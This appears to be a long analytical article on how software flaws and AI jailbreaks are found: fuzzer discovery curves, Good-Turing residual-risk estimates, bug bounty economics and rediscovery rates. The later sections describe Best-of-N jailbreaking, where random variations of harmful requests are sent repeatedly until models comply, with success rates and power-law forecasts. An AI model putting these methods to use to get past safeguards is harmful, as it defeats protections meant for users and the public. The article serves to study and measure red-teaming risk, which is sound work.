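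A simple calculation favors running twelve different fuzzers for a month over running one for a year. Suppose one fuzzer finds 20 flaws in its first month and two more each time its total running time doubles. A year is about 3.6 doublings of a month, so it ends the year with about 27 flaws. If twelve different fuzzers would each find 20 in a month, eleven of them need to add only seven flaws between them that the first missed, so their findings could overlap almost completely and still match the single fuzzer's total. This leaves out the cost of building eleven more fuzzers, which may be far higher than the cost of running them.

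How much the new fuzzer adds depends on how much its chances of hitting each flaw differ from the old one's. Twelve copies of one fuzzer would only continue the old curve and, by the logarithmic law, end up with the same 27 flaws. A fuzzer that builds its files differently may easily hit a flaw that the old one had a one in a billion chance of hitting. In the earlier example of a program that reacts only to the number 42, a fuzzer that tries small numbers first would succeed almost at once, while random guessing would take months.

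The Python story is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't include a comparison with another day of the old fuzzer. Zhao and Liu's simulated attacker used an identical fuzzer and still found bugs that a much larger search had missed. Luck can therefore explain one or two new bugs, but is unlikely to explain a large batch found in a day on a program whose curve had gone flat. A fair test would be to run the new fuzzer and a fresh copy of the old one for the same time, then count the bugs each found that the original search had missed. The libxml2 run complicates the story further because AFL began a second stretch of growth without anyone replacing it.

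Security researchers who commented on Böhme and Falk's results on Twitter mostly agreed that better fuzzers were a better investment than more machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, wrote that better ways of mutating inputs and using feedback can cut the cost by orders of magnitude. In the formula, extra effort increases *n*, while the skill of the person who builds the fuzzer changes the *q*ᵢ. When the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of effort, making every remaining flaw ten times as likely to be found helps as much as using ten times the machines, and it saves more machines in a larger search.

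### Estimating the risk that remains

A tester deciding whether to continue needs to estimate what the search has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes a method for this from ecology. An ecologist collecting insects in a rain forest sees the common species many times and some rare ones only once, and has to estimate how many species are still unseen. *STADS* treats a program's inputs as insects and its behaviors as species. A species might be a bug or a path through the code.

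The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input shows a new species is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Böhme uses the same formula throughout his framework to estimate residual risk.

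The estimate works without knowing the individual probabilities. A species stays unseen through *n* inputs with probability (1 − *q*ᵢ)^*n*, and the next input then shows it with probability *q*ᵢ. The true chance of seeing a new species is therefore the sum of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)^*n* over all species. The expected number of species seen exactly once is the sum of *n* × *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1). Dividing this by *n* gives almost exactly the first sum. Species seen once were nearly missed, and there tend to be many of them when many others remain unseen.

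Böhme tried the estimate while running AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image-decoding library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes, but it had reached 447 paths through the code exactly once each. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a residual risk of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been reached exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

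The estimate uses paths because there were no crashes to count. In Böhme's setup, any new kind of crash also counts as a new species, so a new crash can't be more likely than a new species. The estimate is therefore an upper limit, and the true risk of a crash may be much lower. The estimate is also per input, which can make the risk sound smaller than it is. The fuzzer had made about 61 million inputs in the second 12 hours, so even a risk of eight in ten million could still mean dozens of new paths in the next 12 hours.

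The basic estimate assumes that inputs are independent, come from the same random process, and each show exactly one species. It covers only inputs that this fuzzer could produce. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the chance that an attacker finds something the tester missed, provided that the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer. The estimate doesn't cover an attacker with a different fuzzer, who has a different discovery curve.

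### Corrections for fuzzers that adapt

Grey-box fuzzers break the assumption that all inputs come from the same process. When AFL adds a seed that gets deeper into a program, some bugs become easier to hit during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates of residual risk are then much too low. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

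They proposed two kinds of correction. One counts the species seen exactly once since the fuzzer added its most recent seed, or its most recent few. The other makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer uses that seed.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found an error in the opposite direction. Testers often count pieces of code as species, and one input can reach many pieces. In one of their invented examples, after 99 inputs, four pieces of code have each been reached by only one input. The 100th input follows a long, rarely used path and raises that number to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

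In tests on eight real programs with a black-box fuzzer, the change cut the median error to about a fifth of its previous level. Testers who used the old estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time.

The new method helped less with grey-box fuzzing. The correction based on the latest seed gave estimates that were, on average, more than 2,000 times too low. Averaging over seeds gave estimates about 70 times too high, and adding Lee and Böhme's change reduced this to about 30. A tester can at least be cautious with an estimate 30 times too high, but one 2,000 times too low could lead a developer to release software that still has easily found flaws.

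### What carries over to language models

The formula for *S*(*n*) applies to language models with little change. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, but *q*ᵢ can include both the chance of trying the prompt and the chance that the model complies. Known flaws should also take little effort to find again, so someone who sends prompts twice as fast should come across a known jailbreak in half the time.

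Logarithmic growth depends on how the probabilities are spread, which someone has to measure for each model and each kind of attacker. The curve is also of little use for a weakly defended model. When 77% of an expert's combinations of techniques work, as they did against Grok 4.5, finding the first jailbreak takes almost no effort. The Microsoft post excluded similarly weak programs from its derivation because they aren't ready for fuzzing.

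The assumption that attempts are independent suits some searches of a model better than others. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly sends a model the same kind of query and uses an extended Good-Turing method to estimate how much it knows but hasn't yet shown. The method assumes that each piece of knowledge comes up at its own fixed rate, which is plausible when the queries don't change. A human attacker who changes approach after every refusal, or an automated attacker that uses feedback, is more like a grey-box fuzzer. For these attackers, the standard estimate of residual risk may be far too low.

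The biggest difficulty is deciding which successes are the same flaw. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts on a model succeed, each with a different wording. If each wording counts as a separate flaw, there are 20 flaws seen once, and the estimated residual risk is 20/1,000, or 2%. If the 20 are all versions of three techniques that each succeeded several times, no flaw was seen exactly once and the estimate is zero. Mistakes by a judge model add to the problem, because a harmless answer wrongly marked as a new kind of failure will often appear only once, and the estimate is based on flaws seen once.

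*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next session with an AI system shows a new kind of failure. The limit held in experiments where one session could show several failures, which the standard Good-Turing estimate can't handle. It also held when a failure counted as new only if its description was different enough from all the earlier ones. But the true chance in that test was defined by the same rule, so a stricter or looser rule would have given a different value.

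AI models also have no good equivalent of the paths a fuzzer records through code. Böhme could estimate a risk for libjpeg-turbo without seeing a crash because the fuzzer had recorded thousands of paths, including hundreds that came up only once. Someone whose 1,000 attempts on a model all fail has nothing similar to count. Their Good-Turing estimate is zero divided by 1,000, which is zero even if the next idea is certain to work.

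The model may also change during the search. Fixing a bug in ordinary software usually leaves the chances of hitting other bugs about the same, but retraining a model or adding a classifier to stop one jailbreak can make many others harder and may make a few easier. A discovery curve from before the change is then a poor guide to how much effort the next jailbreak will take.

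## Many hunters or a few experts: evidence from bug bounties

Running a fuzzer for longer moves a tester further along the same discovery curve. Adding a person may do more, because they know different things and can start a new curve. The software developer Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for adding people when he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that somebody will find each bug easily. Programmers call this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

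Taken literally, the claim is almost impossible to refute. Even if each person has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a flaw, a crowd of 5,000 will almost certainly include someone who does. Whenever a flaw goes unnoticed, a defender can reply that too few people were looking. A more useful question is how many extra flaws each new person finds, and at what cost. Payment records from bug bounties can help answer this, although they leave out failed searches.

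### What each new hunter adds

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) uses data on the payments that 35 public programs had made through HackerOne up to February 2016. Across these programs, the number of flaws found grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a program with ten times as many hunters as another had about 12.6 times as many finds. Under the logarithmic law for fuzzers, by contrast, ten times the effort only adds a fixed number of finds.

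Individual hunters did much less well as they continued. To measure this, the researchers multiplied two quantities. *P*ₖ is how often hunters get as far as their *k*th find in a program, and *R*ₖ is how much they have earned in total by then. The product is the expected payoff:

*U*ₖ = *P*ₖ × *R*ₖ

Within one program, *R*ₖ grew as *k*^1.40 and *P*ₖ fell as *k*^(−1.85), so the expected payoff fell as *k*^(−0.45). By the tenth find, a hunter had earned about 25 times as much as for the first, but a tenth find was about 71 times rarer than a first. The expected payoff at the tenth find was therefore about 35% of that at the first. When the researchers counted each hunter's finds across all programs, the expected payoff instead rose slowly and was about 55% higher at the tenth find than at the first. Hunters thus have good reason to switch programs after some success in one.

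Maillart and colleagues explain the decline by supposing that each person has a particular mix of skills and habits of thought that lets them find only a limited set of flaws. Once those run out, they struggle to find more, but a newcomer with a different mix can still do well. Maillart and colleagues therefore recommend that programs put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping successful ones. They also criticize Uber for using its bounty to find people to hire, since this could discourage hunters who don't expect a job offer.

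The figures are weaker support for large crowds than they look. They come from payments, so a hunter was probably counted only after finding something. If so, a thousand more people could have joined a program and found nothing without changing its count of hunters or finds. When every counted hunter has at least one find, finds will tend to rise roughly in proportion to hunters. Exact proportion would give an exponent of 1, and the measured exponent is close to that, at 1.10. Programs that offer more software to attack may also attract more hunters and have more flaws to find. A better test would add hunters to randomly chosen programs and see what changed.

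The decline for individuals may also reflect hunters losing interest. Suppose a hunter's chance of finding another flaw never changes, but half of all hunters quit after each find. *P*ₖ would then halve at every step, even though nobody had run out of ideas. The researchers had no data on how long people spent searching, so they couldn't separate hunters who tried and failed from those who had stopped trying.

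There is better evidence that finding flaws gets harder for the crowd as a whole. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries slowed after a program's launch, with the same exponent of 0.4 that Lohn and Jackson use in their model. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analyzed a larger set of HackerOne records, from August 2014 to January 2020. Programs at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th percentile, other things being equal. That is a large difference, because the median program received only four.

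### What a crowd costs compared with staff

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for two web browsers over about three years. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or $3,000 each. Google offered a few large rewards and many small ones, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Others, including the companies' own staff, found the rest.

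The researchers also compared the cost of the bounty programs with that of an employee. According to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, they put the Chrome program at $485 a day, the Firefox program at $658 and one developer on a browser security team at about $500. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most successful internal researcher found 263 flaws. For about the price of one employee, the Chrome program found 41% more flaws than the best employee did, and presumably beat a typical employee by much more.

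This comparison is useful to a company choosing between a bounty and another hire, but it is weak evidence about how efficiently crowds search, because it leaves out the hunters' unpaid time. If hunters spent a hypothetical average of 100 hours per paid flaw, including the time of those who never found one, the 371 flaws would have taken 37,100 hours, or about six people working full time for three years. The crowd would have done six times as much work as the employee for 41% more finds. Finifter and colleagues found that bounty hunting typically paid less than a full-time job, so a good deal of the effort was probably unpaid.

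Payments to hunters also leave out the cost of running a program. Sridhar and Ng describe a later analysis that put the average cost of a public program at $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two software engineers in Britain. That figure excluded the fees of platforms such as HackerOne and the staff time needed to check reports.

### Why a few hunters find so much

In most bounty programs, a small group finds a large share of the bugs. According to a figure that Sridhar and Ng cite, the top 7% of hackers submitted nearly 40% of valid reports. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who earned a reward from Chrome or Firefox earned only one.

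Maillart and colleagues measured the same pattern within programs. The number of hunters with more than *x* finds fell as *x*^(−1.63), so about one in 43 hunters with more than two finds had more than 20. If this relationship held for all hunters, the top 7% would make about 36% of the finds, close to the share that Sridhar and Ng cite.

The top 7% may find more flaws because they work longer, not because they are far more skilled than everyone else. Suppose seven of every 100 hunters search for 18 hours a week, the other 93 search for two hours, and everyone finds flaws at the same rate per hour. The seven would make 40% of the finds. Differences of this size are plausible, since most hunters work part time and 27% are full-time students, according to Sridhar and Ng.

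Luck also concentrates finds among a few hunters. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled hunters work equally long and make an average of one find each. By chance alone, the luckiest 70 will make about 23% of the finds. Luck matters less when hunters have longer records. If the average were ten finds each, the luckiest 70 would make about 11%.

An early success can also lead to more opportunities. When HackerOne last reported the figure before Sridhar and Ng's study, 79% of its programs were private, or invitation-only. Companies invite people who seem to have suitable skills, so a hunter with a few good finds is more likely to be invited. Private programs also have fewer participants, which leaves more flaws for each to find. Two hunters who began with equal skill could end up with very different totals because one was lucky in the first month.

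Better evidence for skill would be a record of finds per hour that included failures, or the same people repeatedly outperforming others on new targets. Hiring by Google and Mozilla is a weak substitute. SecurityWeek reported that by 2013 each company had hired at least three regular participants in its bug bounty program. People who had read these hunters' reports evidently expected their success to continue, though they may have been hiring for persistence as much as for skill.

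### What higher pay changes

If search effort were the main limit on a bounty program, paying more should bring in more reports. Sridhar and Ng estimated that the *price elasticity of supply*, the percentage change in valid reports when pay rises by 1%, is between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program. At that rate, doubling every reward would increase reports by only 7% to 15%, which is less than one extra report a month for a program that receives four a month.

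They think the true figure is probably higher, because they had no data on how serious each flaw was. A company that pays more may be asking for flaws that are harder to find, which would hide some of the effect of higher pay. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programs, and the finding that small companies can do well without paying much suits its business. The statistical model also left more than 60% of the variation in reports unexplained.

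Google provided a clearer test in July 2024, when it raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers and academic collaborators, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The total number of flaws rose by about 37%, but the study couldn't establish that the higher rewards caused the increase.

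Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional increased much more, from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the average payment for them rose by 157%. That gives an elasticity of 1.34, several times what Sridhar and Ng had found. Google received reports of about three more flaws a month in its most sensitive products, while two other Google programs whose rewards hadn't changed saw no similar growth. The numbers are small, however, and the plausible range for the elasticity is 0.36 to 5.39. The result also depends on what counts as a valuable flaw. For all flaws that reviewers graded as high or critical in severity, the elasticity was only 0.24.

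With the higher rewards, about as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a small group of them were unusually productive in their first six months. Existing hunters also accounted for a larger share of the best finds. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals go where the pay is best, while other hunters report flaws they come across by accident and care little about the exact reward. HackerOne's program managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that the best hackers respond most to money and beginners respond least.

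Even this study can't separate skill from effort. The productive newcomers may have been more skilled than earlier ones, or they may have worked longer because the rewards were higher. Wang and colleagues list both explanations, along with the possibility that rival programs had lost some of their best people to Google. Whichever explanation is right, large rewards for hard flaws seem to buy more of a few productive people's time, whereas higher rewards for easy flaws may buy very little.

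### When two people find the same flaw

*Rediscovery*, in which two searchers independently find the same flaw, gives another way to test Raymond's claim. If ten hunters each find ten flaws at random in a program that has 100, about 61% of any one hunter's finds will also be found by at least one other hunter. If the program has 10,000 flaws, the figure is below 1%. Frequent rediscovery therefore suggests that the program has few flaws to find.

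*Capture-recapture* turns the number of collisions into an estimate of how many flaws exist. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. For software, suppose one team finds 20 flaws, a second team finds 30, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, and it found 30, there must be 100 in total. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and *m* are the same, the estimated total is:

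*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

The two teams have found 44 different flaws between them, so about 56 remain. If 15 flaws had been on both lists, the estimated total would have been 40, and only five would remain.

The estimate is reliable only if the teams work independently and all the flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws, which each team has a 50% chance of finding, and 950 hard ones, which each team has a 1% chance of finding. On average, each team finds between 34 and 35 flaws, and about 13 are found by both, so the formula gives a total of about 95 instead of 1,000. The estimate is too low because nearly all the flaws that both teams find are easy ones, so the overlap gives little indication of how many hard ones there are.

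Differences in technique cause the opposite error. If one team reads the code and the other uses a fuzzer, their finds may overlap little even if the program has few flaws, and the formula will then overestimate the total. Ablon and Bogart (2017) point out in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that even deeply buried flaws can have a high rate of rediscovery when everyone uses the same techniques.

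### Why the published rates disagree

Ablon and Bogart's study for the RAND Corporation is one of the few to use data on flaws that their finders kept secret. A private research group gave the two researchers details of 207 *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked how often someone else had found and published the same flaw. Over the whole period, this had happened to about 40% of the flaws. In the median year, 5.76% of the flaws still secret at the start became public by the end. The median over 90 days was 0.87%.

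*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records instead. Its first version, in July 2017, put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%. Later that month, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) announced two mistakes in the paper, and a revised version came out in October. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a Black Hat presentation by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, gave a lower estimate of 10% to 15%, along with rates for each piece of software.

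| Study | Flaws | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, within a year | Private collection of 207 | 5.8% (median) |
| Ablon and Bogart, over 14 years | Same collection | about 40% |
| Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL | 85 | 2.4% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 1,739 | 6.2% |
| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | 473 | 17.1% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 352 | 21.9% |

The studies looked at different groups of searchers. Ablon and Bogart measured how often public finders found the same flaws as a private group, which may have been looking for other kinds of flaws with other methods. They note that manual analysis often finds different flaws than fuzzing does. Many of the people in the public records were reporting to the same company, perhaps with the same tools and for the same rewards, so their findings should overlap more often.

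The rediscovery rate also depends on how quickly companies fix flaws, because a fixed flaw can't be found again. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the original disclosure. Slower fixes would probably lead to higher rates.

The RAND figure also depends on the choice of statistic. In a separate analysis of 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts an average of 6.9 years before someone else publishes the flaw. They assumed that the risk of publication stays constant over time, which implies that about 13% of the flaws become public each year. That is more than twice the usually quoted 5.76%, and it nearly removes the disagreement between the two research groups. The two RAND figures cover different sets of exploits, and one is a median while the other comes from an average.

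Neither dataset is good enough to settle the rediscovery rate. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty founder, told CyberScoop that the RAND sample was "incredibly small" and that the Harvard study mixed different types of software (*Black Hat attendees are very vocal about the VEP*). Some rates for single products are also very uncertain. The OpenSSL figure, for example, comes from two rediscoveries among 85 flaws, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 8%.

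All of these yearly rates are far below what we would expect if many people were searching a small pool of easy flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that collisions may be rare because flaws are so plentiful that searchers seldom pick the same one, or because flaws are so hard to find that few people find any. If flaws are plentiful, ordinary newcomers should keep finding new ones. If they are hard to find, a company needs the few people who can find them, and a larger crowd helps mainly by making it more likely that one of those people takes part.

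The RAND results are hard to reconcile with the idea that crowds soon find everything. More than half of the private group's flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended, and about a quarter of exploits were expected to last more than nine and a half years. Some of the flaws were in widely used systems such as Windows and Linux, which weakens the possible defense of Raymond that too few people had been looking.

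### Cheap reports and scarce reviewers

Almost all of this evidence predates AI tools that could write a convincing report. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly to avoid their effects. They write that in 2025 a wave of AI-written "slop" greatly increased the workload of the people who check reports, sometimes to a critical degree.

Checking reports was already a large part of running a bug bounty. Even in Google's program, most reports didn't lead to any change in a product. Sridhar and Ng cite figures from HackerOne in which public programs, which anyone could join, had about 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

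The smaller the share of valid reports, the more a company spends on checking reports for each real flaw it finds. Suppose an engineer needs one hour to check a report, at a cost of $100. If one report in five is valid, the company spends $500 per real flaw. If AI tools add so many invalid reports that only one in 50 is valid, it spends $5,000, even though the hunters and the flaws are as good as before. That $5,000 is more than the average reward in either browser program that Finifter and colleagues studied.

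AI tools also shift some of the work of weeding out failed ideas from hunters to companies. Bounties were cheap for companies because hunters discarded their own failed ideas and charged nothing for the time. With an AI tool, a hunter can turn a failed idea into a plausible report in minutes, and the company's engineers then have to spend an hour finding out that it's wrong.

One response is to make part of a bounty private, as GitHub did. Requiring an invitation cuts the number of reports to check, but it can exclude people with no track record who know something unusual. If Maillart and colleagues are right about why crowds work, a program needs those people most.

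Reports may become easier to handle as AI models improve, because better models make fewer false claims and companies can also use them to check reports. Wang and colleagues leave open how well this works. But if most AI-written reports turn out to be correct, engineers will have more real flaws to fix, and many hunters will report the same ones.

### Whether finding flaws is becoming a commodity

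In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that finding flaws is not becoming a commodity, because if it were, the prices that brokers pay for exploits they can resell would be falling. He puts the top price at $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million now. Some people in the security industry disagree, and say that anyone with a good AI model can find flaws, so the skill will soon be worth very little and companies should spend their money on checking reports and fixing flaws. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, and his article ends with an offer of a code audit.

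Vlcek agrees with the other side that shallow flaws have become cheap to find, especially in code that nobody has examined closely. But he argues that rare flaws keep their price because an exploit is valuable only while few people know about it. If a simple request to a public model turns up a flaw, anyone else using that model can find it too, so it is worth almost nothing to a broker.

The broker prices are weak evidence of how hard flaws are to find, though. The highest price is for a set of exploits that can take over a modern phone without its owner doing anything. Building such a set takes engineering as well as discovery, and stronger phone defenses could raise its price even if individual flaws became cheaper to find. Buyers may also have more money than they did in 2016. Ablon and Bogart concluded that an exploit's price comes mostly from its value to the buyer and the lack of supply,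 and less from labor. A better test would track the cost of finding each additional serious flaw in the same product over several years.

AISLE's own finds fit either argument. In August 2026 the company announced that its system had found six serious flaws in the video program FFmpeg, one of them 19 years old. That an automated tool found a flaw people had missed for so long suggests that discovery is getting easier. But years of fuzzing had missed it too, as had human review. Vlcek expects each improvement in tools to make some hard flaws easy to find and others possible to find for the first time. Like Raymond's claim, this is difficult to test, because finding more flaws can always count as evidence that harder ones remain.

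Vlcek also reports that different tools for analyzing the same code find sets of flaws that barely overlap, although he gives no figures. If he is right, the case for running several different fuzzers applies to these tools too. By contrast, people who all use the same public model will tend to find the same flaws. In the earlier example of 50 easy flaws and 950 hard ones, suppose two teams use the same model, which finds 90% of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones. Each team finds 45 flaws, and if each run misses a random few, about 40 are on both lists. Capture-recapture then gives an estimated total of about 50, so the teams would conclude that they had found nearly everything.

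## What repeated attempts on one model achieve

Bounty records don't separate effort from skill, because the hunters who search longest may also be the most skilled. A cleaner way to measure the effect of effort is to have a program use one simple method on one model thousands of times. If the program learns nothing between attempts, any improvement must come from repetition.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

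In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. For each request, a program sent random variations to a model until the model gave a harmful answer or the program had made 10,000 attempts. A request counted as broken if any attempt produced relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

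The program succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers sent each request once without changes, only 0.6% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none worked on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These were leading models in 2024, but their makers have since replaced them.

The early attempts achieved the most. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 attempts per request succeeded on 41% of the requests, or about 65. Up to 9,900 more attempts on each remaining request succeeded on about 59 more. About 350,000 of the later attempts went to the 35 or so requests that never succeeded, more than 20 times the number made on all requests in the first 100 rounds. On GPT-4o, the first 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

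Luck played a large part in which variations worked. When the researchers sent a successful variation again, it worked only about 30% of the time, and they found no clear pattern that set the successful variations apart. Across 500 attempts, though, varying the request succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as resending the original wording did.

Adding some skill also greatly reduced the number of attempts needed. The researchers combined random variation with another known jailbreak technique, which alone succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination succeeded on 74% within 274 attempts per request, while random variation alone needed about 6,000 to reach that rate.

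### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the results for most models:

−log(success rate) = *C* × *N*^(−*a*)

The success rate is the share of requests broken within *N* attempts, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to each model. Once most requests have been broken, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. At a success rate of 90%, for example, the left side is 0.105 and the unbroken share is 0.10.

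*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists fitted values of *a* from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Halving the remaining failures takes 2^(1/*a*) times as many attempts, or about 15 times for Gemini 1.5 Pro and four times for GPT-4o mini.

A power-law decline is surprisingly slow, because the chance that *N* attempts at a single request all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and this falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each individual request did follow an exponential curve. The power law appeared only when they averaged over all the requests.

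This happens because *p* differs between requests. In a set of 1,000 requests, half might have a one in ten chance of succeeding on each attempt, a quarter a one in 100 chance, and an eighth a one in 1,000 chance, with each further group half as large and a tenth as likely to succeed. The table compares this mixed set with 1,000 requests that all have a one in 100 chance.

| Attempts per request | Still unbroken, equal chances | Still unbroken, mixed chances |
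|---|---|---|
| 10 | 904 | 649 |
| 100 | 366 | 329 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 82 |

In the mixed set, each tenfold increase in attempts eliminates roughly one group and halves the number of requests left. Each group shrinks exponentially as attempts increase, but a harder group always remains.

Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same result for a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, a standard way to describe probabilities that vary. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). To get the average failure rate after *N* attempts, they multiply this density by (1 − *p*)^*N* and integrate over all values of *p*. The multiplication only changes the exponent of (1 − *p*) from *b* − 1 to *b* + *N* − 1, so the integral has a known answer:

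average failure rate = Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *N*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *N*)] ≈ [Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*)] × *N*^(−*a*)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. When *N* is large, Γ(*b* + *N*) / Γ(*a* + *b* + *N*) is close to *N*^(−*a*), which gives the power law. With *a* = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the failure rate, as in the table.

Only *a* affects the exponent, because the requests that still fail after many attempts are those with *p* near zero, where the density depends almost entirely on *p*^(*a* − 1). A smaller *a* means a larger share of very hard requests and slower progress.

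Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception in that the program's success rate rose faster than a power law. The program could jailbreak the model on every request within the allowed attempts, so no very hard requests slowed the average down.

The power law may come partly from how people build tests. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that test designers deliberately choose problems with a wide range of difficulty. They found the same kind of curve when small language models made repeated attempts at 128 math problems, with no safeguard to get past. The exponent for a model could therefore change with the set of requests used to measure it.

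Biroli disputes that the exponent is constant. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of each request's chance of breaking follows a bell curve. This leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent rises with the number of attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, Biroli's formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. At 10,000 attempts, the formula leaves about 0.4% of requests unbroken, compared with 3.7% if the exponent had stayed at 0.5.

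Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 variations of each request, and its predictions were still accurate at 10,000. But the tests covered only small open models, and most of the tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outsider can't do to a closed model. It is still unclear which law better describes the leading closed models.

### Forecasting from a small test

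A developer who knows the shape of the curve can estimate the effect of many attempts from a much smaller test. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. For text requests, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the final attack success rate was high, as would happen if the exponent rose with more attempts.

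Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, started from only 100 attempts per request. A request can fail all 100 times even if its true success rate, *p*, is low rather than zero. Treating the observed success rate as *p* would then lead to the wrong forecast that the request will never succeed.

Feng and colleagues instead fit one Beta distribution to all the requests together. They then project the failure rate from the *n* attempts they made to a larger number *N*:

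failure rate at *N* = failure rate at *n* × (*n* / *N*)^*a*

They tested this on two models with three attack methods and two judges. Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious approach. The largest error was about six points.

Their formula implies that risk grows slowly with more attempts when the exponent *a* is small, although they describe a small exponent as a sign that risk grows quickly. Cutting the failure rate from 20% to 5% takes about 100 times as many attempts when *a* is 0.3, and about ten times as many when *a* is 0.6.

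In their results, as in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the better attack depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random variation had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker, so a developer who tested each request only once would have misjudged which attack was the greater threat.

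GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, is the newest closed model in any of these experiments. Its results show that random variation still worked after 2024, but they are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, many of which have extra filters.

Jones and colleagues instead forecast how dangerous the worst of users' queries will be after a model is released. A company may test 1,000 queries before release, but its users will send far more. The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of their tests, they measured the chance that each query would produce one particular sentence of dangerous information.

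Jones and colleagues take their method from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution, and fit it to the ten most dangerous test queries. In their setup, the negative logarithm of the highest probability then falls as a power of the number of queries.

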